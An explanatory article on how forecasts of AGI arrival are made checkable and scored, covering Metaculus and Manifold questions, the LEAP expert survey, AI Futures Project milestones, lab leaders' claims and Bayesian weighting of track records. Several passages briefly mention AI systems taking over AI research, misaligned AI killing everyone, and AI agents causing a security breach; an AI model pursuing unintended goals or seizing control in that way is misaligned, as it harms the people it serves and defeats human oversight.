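# Forecasting records before AGI: why predictions about AI must be checkable, and how they are scored

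## What a forecasting record is, and who is forecasting AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies, governments and researchers want to know when it will come, but forecasters disagree by decades. In the autumn of 2026, some well-known figures in the industry said AGI already existed, while a few months earlier the median expert on a large survey panel had given 2050. Nobody can yet show who is right, but outsiders can check how the same people did on earlier questions that have since been settled. To do this they need a forecasting record, which is all the predictions a forecaster made on a stated set of questions, together with the outcomes. The record has to include the misses because almost anyone who predicts often enough can point to a few hits.

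### From an opinion to a forecast with an outcome

The claim "AGI is coming soon" can hardly turn out false, so before a claim like it can enter a forecasting record, someone has to write a question with a definite answer. One such question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020 and closes in December 2199. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a website that publishes questions, takes forecasts from anyone who signs up, and stores them with their dates.

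The title alone leaves room for dispute, so the question comes with resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding the outcome, written before anyone knows it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, repeats them. One unified software system must meet every criterion, and at least some humans must be able to do each task on the list. The first criterion is a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, a human judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In the adversarial kind, the judges have instructions to make it hard for the machine to pass as a person, and here the participants may send images and audio files as well as text. The resolution is the official decision, under these rules, on what happened and when.

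Each forecaster on this question gives a probability forecast, which spreads 100% over the possible dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts of about 1,900 users into its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On 26 October 2026, the Community Prediction was a 25% chance that a general AI system, as the question defines it, would arrive by 26 March 2028, a 50% chance by 8 November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

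The question has not resolved, so it does not yet count towards anyone's record, although a forecaster who was certain in 2020 that AGI would arrive by 2025 was wrong. Forecasters build their records on questions that resolve sooner. In the same list on Metaculus, 121 people forecast whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would claim within 30 days of releasing its model GPT-5 that the model was AGI. That question resolved to No, so each of the 121 now has one more forecast on their record, and those who gave Yes a lower probability did better.

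A tournament puts many questions to the same people over a fixed period and ranks them by score. The general AI question would suit a tournament poorly, because the organisers could not know when they would be able to announce a winner. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on the resolution, and the price serves as the forecast. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Its copy of the general AI question resolves by the same criteria, and at one point showed an expected date in 2036. That looks about six years later than the Community Prediction, but some of the gap may arise because an expected date is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival raises an average much more than a median.

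The two sites also differ in strictness. *Long list of AI questions* contrasts the explicit and rigorous questions that Metaculus wants with Manifold's "anything goes" approach. The list also marks some questions about AI as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort, though its compilers admit that the line they drew was fairly arbitrary.

### Where the demand for records came from

The habit of keeping such records comes from the study of political forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He had them assign probabilities to definite outcomes, then compared their forecasts with what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules such as extending the recent trend.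 Most of them had never had a chance to learn this, because a commentator can spend a whole career without making a forecast that could be proved wrong.

From 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to find more accurate forecasters. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won with the Good Judgment Project, a team of several thousand volunteers. They called their most accurate participants, about the top 2%, superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a survey that includes some superforecasters, describes high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a continuous public tournament, as a second way to qualify. The paper also cites 2015 work by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years. A lucky streak would have faded, so the title is evidence of skill. But the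 IARPA tournament's questions were geopolitical, and most resolved within about a year, so the title alone is weak evidence of a person's judgment of AGI.

"AI forecasting" has two meanings now that software also enters forecasting tournaments. It can mean people forecasting the progress of AI, as everyone in the dispute about AGI does, or AI systems forecasting elections, wars or prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, finds no conclusive evidence in the results it examined that any bot equals a superforecaster. Even a system that forecasts elections very well could be useless for predicting when AGI will arrive.

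### Who forecasts AGI, and what they mean by it

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, examined five kinds of forecaster and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. But three sources publish probabilities along with a description of what they are forecasting, so they are the best place to start.

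The most conventional of these is a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of questionnaires for AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that round, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is 2025 performance, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than directly forecasting when it would arrive.

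Besides its question on the first general AI system, Metaculus has a question with less demanding criteria, about a "weakly general" system. The Decoder wrote in 2023 that such a system should be able to do things a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from an image and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works.

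The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its members mostly avoid the word AGI and forecast narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a further milestone, at which AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

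| Source and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039–2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028–October 2036 |
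| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First weakly general AI system | Median September 2027, middle half September 2026–November 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Part of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI. The clearest evidence is the pair of Metaculus questions, whose medians on the same day were more than three years apart, though the two drew nearly the same number of forecasters. The obvious reason is that one question sets a higher bar than the other. Definitions can vary even within a single publication. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's results describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile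 in the main text.

The survey's 2050 also differs from the other forecasts because it assumes that a majority of the panel will come to agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is only a guide, because it treats medians from two questions as if one person held both. Comparing 2050 directly with Metaculus's November 2030 therefore understates the gap between the two forecasts.

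Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because forecasters also expect different things to happen. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the panel's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so TED-AI is the harder target on ability and one would expect later dates for it. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of its own version of AGI by 2039. The panel's cost limit and the wait for a majority to agree could explain a delay of some years, but it is hard to see how they could explain a gap this large.

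They also had different evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues name this report as the biggest reason for their new dates. The survey and Metaculus's October figures both came before the report, and may become outdated once those forecasters have had time to react to it.

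People who have seen the report still disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written on 18 November, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and complained that people discussing timelines variously mean a capability, an effect on the physical world, or the moment after which humans can no longer change the course of events. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the evidence behind such forecasts. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. He notes that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data, so his argument does not directly test what METR found there.

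### What the heads of laboratories say

Statements by executives get far more attention than any of these figures and are usually much less exact. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is among the more careful. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, but he attached no probability to those dates. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.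 That aim is reasonable, but it makes his words harder to read as a plain estimate.

The Free Press Journal reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would arrive within two to three years, so between January 2027 and January 2028. The prediction uses "almost all" twice and gives no test for it, so people may well disagree about the outcome even after that period ends.

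Other claims leave out more. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined two from September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), points out that Benaich gives a year but no definition by which to grade the prediction. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" (Anews, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026), but he gave no date after which the claim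 could be marked wrong.

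## The argument for building a record before AGI

Claims that nobody can grade, like Wang's and Benaich's, do not help anyone decide how far to trust the people who make them. The case for asking more of forecasters, and for asking now, has five premises:

1. People have to make decisions about AGI before it arrives.
2. Informed people disagree about it, and outsiders cannot settle the matter by judging the reasoning alone.
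3. Past accuracy on related questions is evidence of future accuracy.
4. Only predictions fixed in advance show accuracy.
5. A useful record takes years to build, so forecasters have to start early.

Much of the public argument about these premises dates from 2022 and is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI risk. By then he thought it nearly certain that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers should give this view no more weight than that of any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky's forecast was about danger rather than dates, but his readers, like anyone who hears a confident date for AGI, had to decide how much weight to give it.

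### Decisions come before the outcome

Governments can only prepare for AGI before it exists. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, uses jobs as an example in his *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*. He thinks governments will probably spend many billions of dollars responding to AI's economic effects. Economists have the most influence over that policy now, but some AI researchers think they are badly mistaken about the next few years. Officials will have to decide which group to believe before anyone knows which was right.

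Some people doubt that the decisions depend on anyone's exact probabilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the comments under Garfinkel's post that they seldom do. Even if Yudkowsky were twice as confident as he should be, Ngo said, that error would be negligible to someone making grants in AI safety, compared with everything else they don't know. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed: "When your job is to make decisions right now, the specific credences matter." His example was work on preventing pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, roughly the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, this work makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000. At Shah's own estimate of the danger, below 50%, it keeps more than half its value.

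Ngo answered that people should correct Yudkowsky's number for overconfidence and then give the corrected view part of the weight, rather than adopt the raw number. In his illustration, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and Ngo is 10% sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces about 20% (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10). The project then looks twice as good as it did to Ngo alone, rather than nine times as good, as it would if he adopted the 90%. Ngo chose both the halving and the 30% for the sake of the example. A real grantmaker would need a basis for those numbers, and a forecasting record is one of the few available.

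Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, objects on more practical grounds. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he writes that the enthusiasm for forecasting among effective altruists, who have paid for much of the work, "hasn't proven very useful". Rosenberg replies that his institute has informed decisions at AI companies and advised US national security officials, but that he cannot share most of the details. He may well be right, but this is an awkward defence for a field that asks everyone else for claims that outsiders can check. If Abramovitch is right, people will still have to make decisions about AGI before it arrives, but a forecasting record will be of little use if they don't consult it.

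### Why reading the arguments does not settle it

The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagree a great deal. In the first rounds, in 2025, the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, among the hardest open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Across all questions, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Anyone who relies on a single expert therefore faces about as much uncertainty from the choice of expert as from that expert's own doubts.

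Knowing the experts' professions doesn't help either. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another on each question, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

The alternative to building a forecasting record is to judge arguments about AI on their merits. Readers can examine the assumptions of a good model of AI progress before any predictions resolve. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* complains that accurate forecasters often publish numbers on important questions without a complete argument for them, and asks, "Where is this model of the world?" Ngo similarly thinks the main benefit of trusting a thinker is learning which ideas to take seriously.

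Readers can rule out some forecasts by examining the arguments for them. Garfinkel does this with Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would improve itself and transform the world almost at once. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel finds this far too weak to support such an extreme prediction.

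But several arguments usually still seem plausible after this kind of reading. For example, *The rationale-shaped hole* gives most credit to a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI risk work together to find the points their disagreement depended on, but the writer could not use those points to improve his or her own model of the world. A legislator who has only an afternoon for the subject is unlikely to do better than someone who thinks this carefully about forecasting.

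### How past accuracy becomes weight

Suppose an outsider starts out trusting two forecasters, A and B, equally. On every question A says 70% and B says 50%, and 70% of the events happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, compares the probabilities that A and B gave to what actually happened. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Each event that fails to happen multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. After ten questions, seven of which came true, the odds are

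1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3 to 1 in favour of A.

That is not much, and if only six of the ten events had happened, the result would have been 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.98, putting B very slightly ahead. After 100 questions at the original rate, the odds in A's favour would be about 3,700 to 1 if the questions were independent, but questions about AI often are not.

Suppose A gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and B gives 60%. If skill on short-range questions carries over to AGI dates, which is very uncertain, the outsider can weight the two forecasts by these odds.

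| Questions resolved | Odds in favour of A | Weight on A | Combined chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% | 32% |
| 40 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 21% |
| 100 | 3,700 to 1 | over 99.9% | 20% |

The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends heavily on how much their forecasts differ, so a poor forecaster can be identified much sooner than the better of two good ones. If B had said 65% each time instead of 50%, the odds after 100 questions would be only about 1.8 to 1.

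Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried this method on himself and Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their probabilities that by 2025 an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. If it happened, the odds would double in Yudkowsky's favour (0.16 / 0.08), and if it did not, they would shift towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84). In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. A commenter called this close to a win for Yudkowsky but doubted that it met the bet's exact terms.

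Before the outcome, a commenter had objected that instead of doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano, a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The formula treats each number as the forecaster's best effort, but these were closer to quick guesses.

Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning without the arithmetic. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thinks these failures make his present confidence less credible. Ngo objected that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". That seems a good reason to read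 Yudkowsky, but as Garfinkel answered, people can be unusually innovative thinkers without their probabilities deserving unusual weight.

Bayes' rule does not penalise a newcomer who has an excellent model but no record. With no resolved questions, there is no likelihood ratio to multiply the prior odds by, and a reader who finds the model convincing can start the newcomer at better than even odds. Most models of AI progress also have consequences for the next year or two, so the newcomer can begin a record right away. But two people can disagree enormously about AGI and still expect much the same from next year. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, and failed to find a clean one that would resolve in time to be useful.

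A forecaster's record combines many events that each happen only once, such as particular elections. This gets around another worry, that AGI will arrive only once and so nobody can check how often it arrives when a forecaster says 30%. According to a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Forecasting is way overrated*, many prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the 2016 US election, then defended themselves afterwards by saying that "1-in-a-100 events do still happen". That is true, and one miss cannot prove that 99% was wrong, but it counts heavily against those outlets when they are compared with other forecasters. Anyone who had given Donald Trump 30% had assigned the actual result about 30 times the probability that the outlets did.

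### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. Suppose forecaster A gives a 60% chance that a company's AI agents will cause a serious security breach within a year, and forecaster B gives 20%. The company believes A and tightens its controls, and no breach happens. Applying Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of B over A (0.8 / 0.4), although A's warning may be the reason B looks right. A forecast that helps prevent what it predicts is called self-defeating.

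A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts. If a prediction of early AGI persuades investors to pay for more chips, and the chips make AGI arrive sooner, the forecaster gets credit for foresight even though the forecast partly caused the outcome. Executives of AI companies are an extreme case, because when they predict what their own systems will do next year, they are partly announcing a plan.

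Forecasts do influence funding for AI research. Rosenberg reports that participants in one of his institute's tournaments predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. According to him, this helped prompt the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks. The new funding probably had little effect on whether the original forecasts came true, because they were about the old tests.

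The usual remedy is a conditional forecast. A could have given one probability for a breach if the company left its controls alone and another if it tightened them. The organisers would score the forecast whose condition came true and cancel the other. Lifland and colleagues did something like this when they gave their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. However, A never gets a score for the cancelled forecast, which may have been the important one. Someone also has to decide whether a slowdown was "substantial", and a forecaster whose date has passed will be tempted to say it was.

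A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, but this doesn't matter much for most short-range questions, because one more forecast on a website will not change a benchmark score. It matters more for famous forecasters and public warnings. People judging a forecaster who warned of a disaster should therefore ask whether anyone acted on the warning before counting it as a miss.

### Why the prediction has to come first

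In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the blogger Jotto999 describes a financial pundit who keeps saying that a recession may be coming but that nobody can know when, and who takes credit every time the market falls. Jotto999 argues that to earn a reputation for forecasting, the pundit would have to register forecasts in advance, word them so that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

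Both sides of the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate can find support in what has happened since, because neither specified in 2008 what would count as winning. Yudkowsky says that events have supported his side more than Hanson's. Garfinkel thinks the past decade supports Hanson on the importance of computing power and data, but he also points out that Hanson praised a project called CYC that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky says he avoids turning his intuitions about AGI dates into probabilities because he fears the probabilities would be "stupider" than the intuitions. Jotto999 replies that Yudkowsky would get better with practice, and that he cannot know how good his intuitions are if he never tests them.

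Even dated predictions can mislead when someone selects them afterwards. Garfinkel says he chose examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, so his list is evidence of some serious misses but is not a forecasting record. Jessica Taylor, who blogs as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Most of the predictions she graded about 2025 overestimated progress, but she warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results from AI.

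Demanding a record tempts forecasters to answer only easy questions. Ngo fears that counting misses favours people who are quieter and say fewer useful things, and people who defer to the consensus instead of stating their own view. Comparing two forecasters only on questions both have answered partly solves this. If both say 99%, the odds between them don't change, so easy questions add nothing to the comparison, however many there are.

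A forecasting record does not help with rare disasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other great catastrophe. On average it takes 50 years for one to occur, and in the meantime predicting no change works well. If one forecaster says 2% every year and a complacent one says 0.1%, then after 49 quiet years the odds favour the complacent forecaster by about 2.6 to 1. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the odds correctly shift to almost 8 to 1 in favour of the other forecaster, but too late to help. For dangers of this kind, a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence, and people have to rely more on the arguments.

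### Starting early without waiting

If ten suitable questions resolve each year, a record of 100 questions takes a decade to build. Metaculus's median forecast puts the first general AI system about four years away. That is enough time for about 40 questions, which in the example of A and B would give odds of 27 to 1 in A's favour. Lifland and colleagues think AI may overtake top experts before 2028. In that case about ten questions would resolve in time, and A would be only a modest favourite.

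Asking more questions helps only if they resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025, partly to find out who predicts most accurately, but many of its early questions are about 2030 or 2040. Rosenberg says the institute is still working out who its top AI forecasters are. He also says surprisingly few of the experts it surveys expect changes as large as heads of AI companies describe, which makes the two views hard to compare. The institute plans to recruit more people who expect such changes. It can score them on future questions, but it can't collect the forecasts they would have made in 2025.

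Demanding a track record could become an excuse for ignoring a sound warning. Someone who sees a real threat in 2026 may have no resolved forecasts until 2028, and a company that dislikes the warning could choose to wait until then. But the argument for records doesn't require waiting. The table gives a combined forecast of 40% even when there is no record, and a decision-maker can act on that. Garfinkel, who wanted people to defer less to Yudkowsky, also wrote that the risks from misaligned AI "deserve extremely serious attention".

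Many precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking whether the risk is 20% or 60%, so forecasters' records don't affect those decisions. Records matter for expensive measures, such as halting a profitable line of research, that make sense at 60% but not at 20%. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%, a listener who can't tell which is more reliable will give half the weight to the one who is wrong. The forecaster who is right therefore loses influence by having no record.

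## What makes a prediction verifiable

A prediction is verifiable if a stranger could grade it years later without asking the forecaster what they meant. It needs a trustworthy date, a deadline, resolution criteria, a stated probability and a judge other than the forecaster. It must also come with a complete list of the forecaster's other predictions.

### A date that others can trust

A trustworthy date shows that the forecaster made the prediction before anyone knew the outcome. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a livestream that the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Harvey (2025) reported this the same week in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, so OpenAI could not later backdate the goal or deny having set it.

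ARC Prize is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post, it wrote that before launching the benchmark it had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people. Readers have only ARC Prize's word for when it believed this. There is little reason to doubt it here, because the prediction turned out wrong and people rarely invent predictions that make them look wrong. A correct prediction first revealed after the result would be nearly worthless as evidence.

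The easiest protection is to publish where another party records the time, as Metaculus does for every forecast. The date on a personal web page is weaker evidence because the owner can edit the page. A web archive such as the Wayback Machine solves this by saving its own copy. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news log on a site that grades predictions about AI, links to archived copies whose addresses contain the time of capture. For example, 20261010075640 means 10 October 2026 at 07:56:40. An archived copy proves that the text existed by the time of capture, but it doesn't rule out that the same person predicted the opposite elsewhere.

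A verifiable prediction needs a dated record of the question's wording. In July 2024, the creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* changed its title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". The creator logged the change, so anyone can see it. Without the log, a trader who had read "by 2025" as "before 2025 began" would appear to have bet on the later deadline.

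Some forecasters can't publish straight away, for instance because they work at an AI company and the prediction would give away a secret. They can use a cryptographic commitment:

1. The forecaster writes down the full prediction and adds a long random string of characters.
2. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns this text into a code of 64 characters, called a hash.
3. The forecaster publishes the hash somewhere with a trustworthy date.
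4. After the outcome, the forecaster publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can run the same function and check that the hash matches.

Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The random string stops people from guessing the prediction before it is revealed. Without it, they could hash "AGI by 2027", "AGI by 2028" and so on until one matched.

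A forecaster can game commitments by publishing ten hashes, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and later revealing only the correct one. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the forecaster published, and should treat any that stay secret after the outcome as misses.

### A deadline, criteria and a probability

A prediction that something will happen can't fail if it has no deadline. Altman's prediction of a research intern had a deadline, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes one without a deadline, from Greg Brockman at the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He thought people looking back in "a couple years" would date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

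Even a deadline can need explaining. *AI 2027*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, dates some events to "Late 2026". The creator of the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had to add that this meant the end of the year.

Resolution criteria are harder to get right. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, graded ten predictions its author had made in mid-January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems got a perfect score in July, so the prediction had clearly come true.

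Another prediction was about AI writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs that software had checked, and the author announced that AI had reached this milestone. Several people then objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The author now calls the outcome ambiguous but feels the milestone was "beaten in spirit". With good criteria, readers would have known in January whether the mathematics alone was enough.

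Criteria also have to depend on public evidence. The creator of the *AI 2027* market avoids questions such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research. *Planned Obsolescence* had a milder version of this problem with a prediction that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Of the two AI models that helped the author with grading, Fable rated it as having probably happened without being documented, and Sol rated it as probably not having happened. The author marked it unclear.

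Forecasters also have to read the criteria. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked whether a question about an "AI-created song" covered a song that people wrote and an AI sang. The reader's estimate ranged from about 5% to 80% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the criteria were one click away.

The last part of the forecast itself is a probability. Planned Obsolescence gave five of the ten predictions about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%, so the author expected roughly five to come true (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If nine came true, or only one, that would be evidence against the probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Altman's earlier prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but he gave no probability, so nobody can say how bad a miss it was. It is very weak evidence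 about his judgment if he was 55% sure, and much stronger evidence if he was 95% sure.

### A judge and a complete list

Someone other than the forecaster should decide the outcome. A person who predicts a score on ARC-AGI-3 can leave this to ARC Prize, which runs the tests and publishes verified results. The Manifold market on the Mathematical Olympiad relied instead on Yudkowsky and Christiano, the two people whose forecasts it was meant to compare. It would resolve to Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. An admission from Christiano would have been convincing, because he had given success the lower probability. The weakness was that Yudkowsky's word alone would also have been enough, even though he stood to gain from a Yes.

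Letting an unnamed group decide the outcome isn't much better. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts". One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms, arguing that such experts are biased.

Planned Obsolescence also fails this condition, since its author both made and graded the predictions. But the post gives reasons for each grade, so a reader who disagrees can regrade the list, though only because the list is complete.

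Completeness matters because a selective record can make luck look like skill. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one person will, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If someone with a perfect score then writes a book about coin flipping, readers who never hear of the other 1,023 people will see ten correct predictions out of ten. Those predictions could have trustworthy dates, clear criteria and an independent judge, and still be lucky guesses. The same thing can happen when hundreds of commentators predict the next year of AI and the press later interviews only those who got it right.

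A complete list of predictions can still be selective. The tasks in the Planned Obsolescence post were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and the post notes that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Grading early can also bias the results, because a prediction that something will happen by December can come true in August but can't fail until the year ends. An August count that left out the open predictions would therefore make AI progress look faster than the final count will. The post avoids this by reporting on all ten predictions, including one that an AI would organise a 100-guest wedding, which was far from coming true.

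AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI and keeps the misses as well as the hits. By 4 September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had settled, with one hit and four misses. The misses came from several people, including Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and the ledger leaves out most of what each of them predicted. Its 20% success rate therefore doesn't measure how accurate any one of them is.

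### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

A question can have detailed criteria and still end up measuring something other than what people care about. Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI system is a good example. In its current wording, a single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a "Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a prize from a former chatbot contest
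- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

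Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* in January 2020. In an earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, passing these tests counted as AGI. That version also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that Metaculus has since dropped. The new name is more accurate, because all four tasks are short and a system could pass them while being unable to do most office jobs. Dropping the limit is more of a problem for the record, because someone who gave a late date in 2020 on account of that limit now has a forecast on an easier question.

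The criteria have also become outdated. Nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to reconstruct its format from archived web pages. Metaculus's administrators have said they take the criterion to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, but someone would have to organise one.

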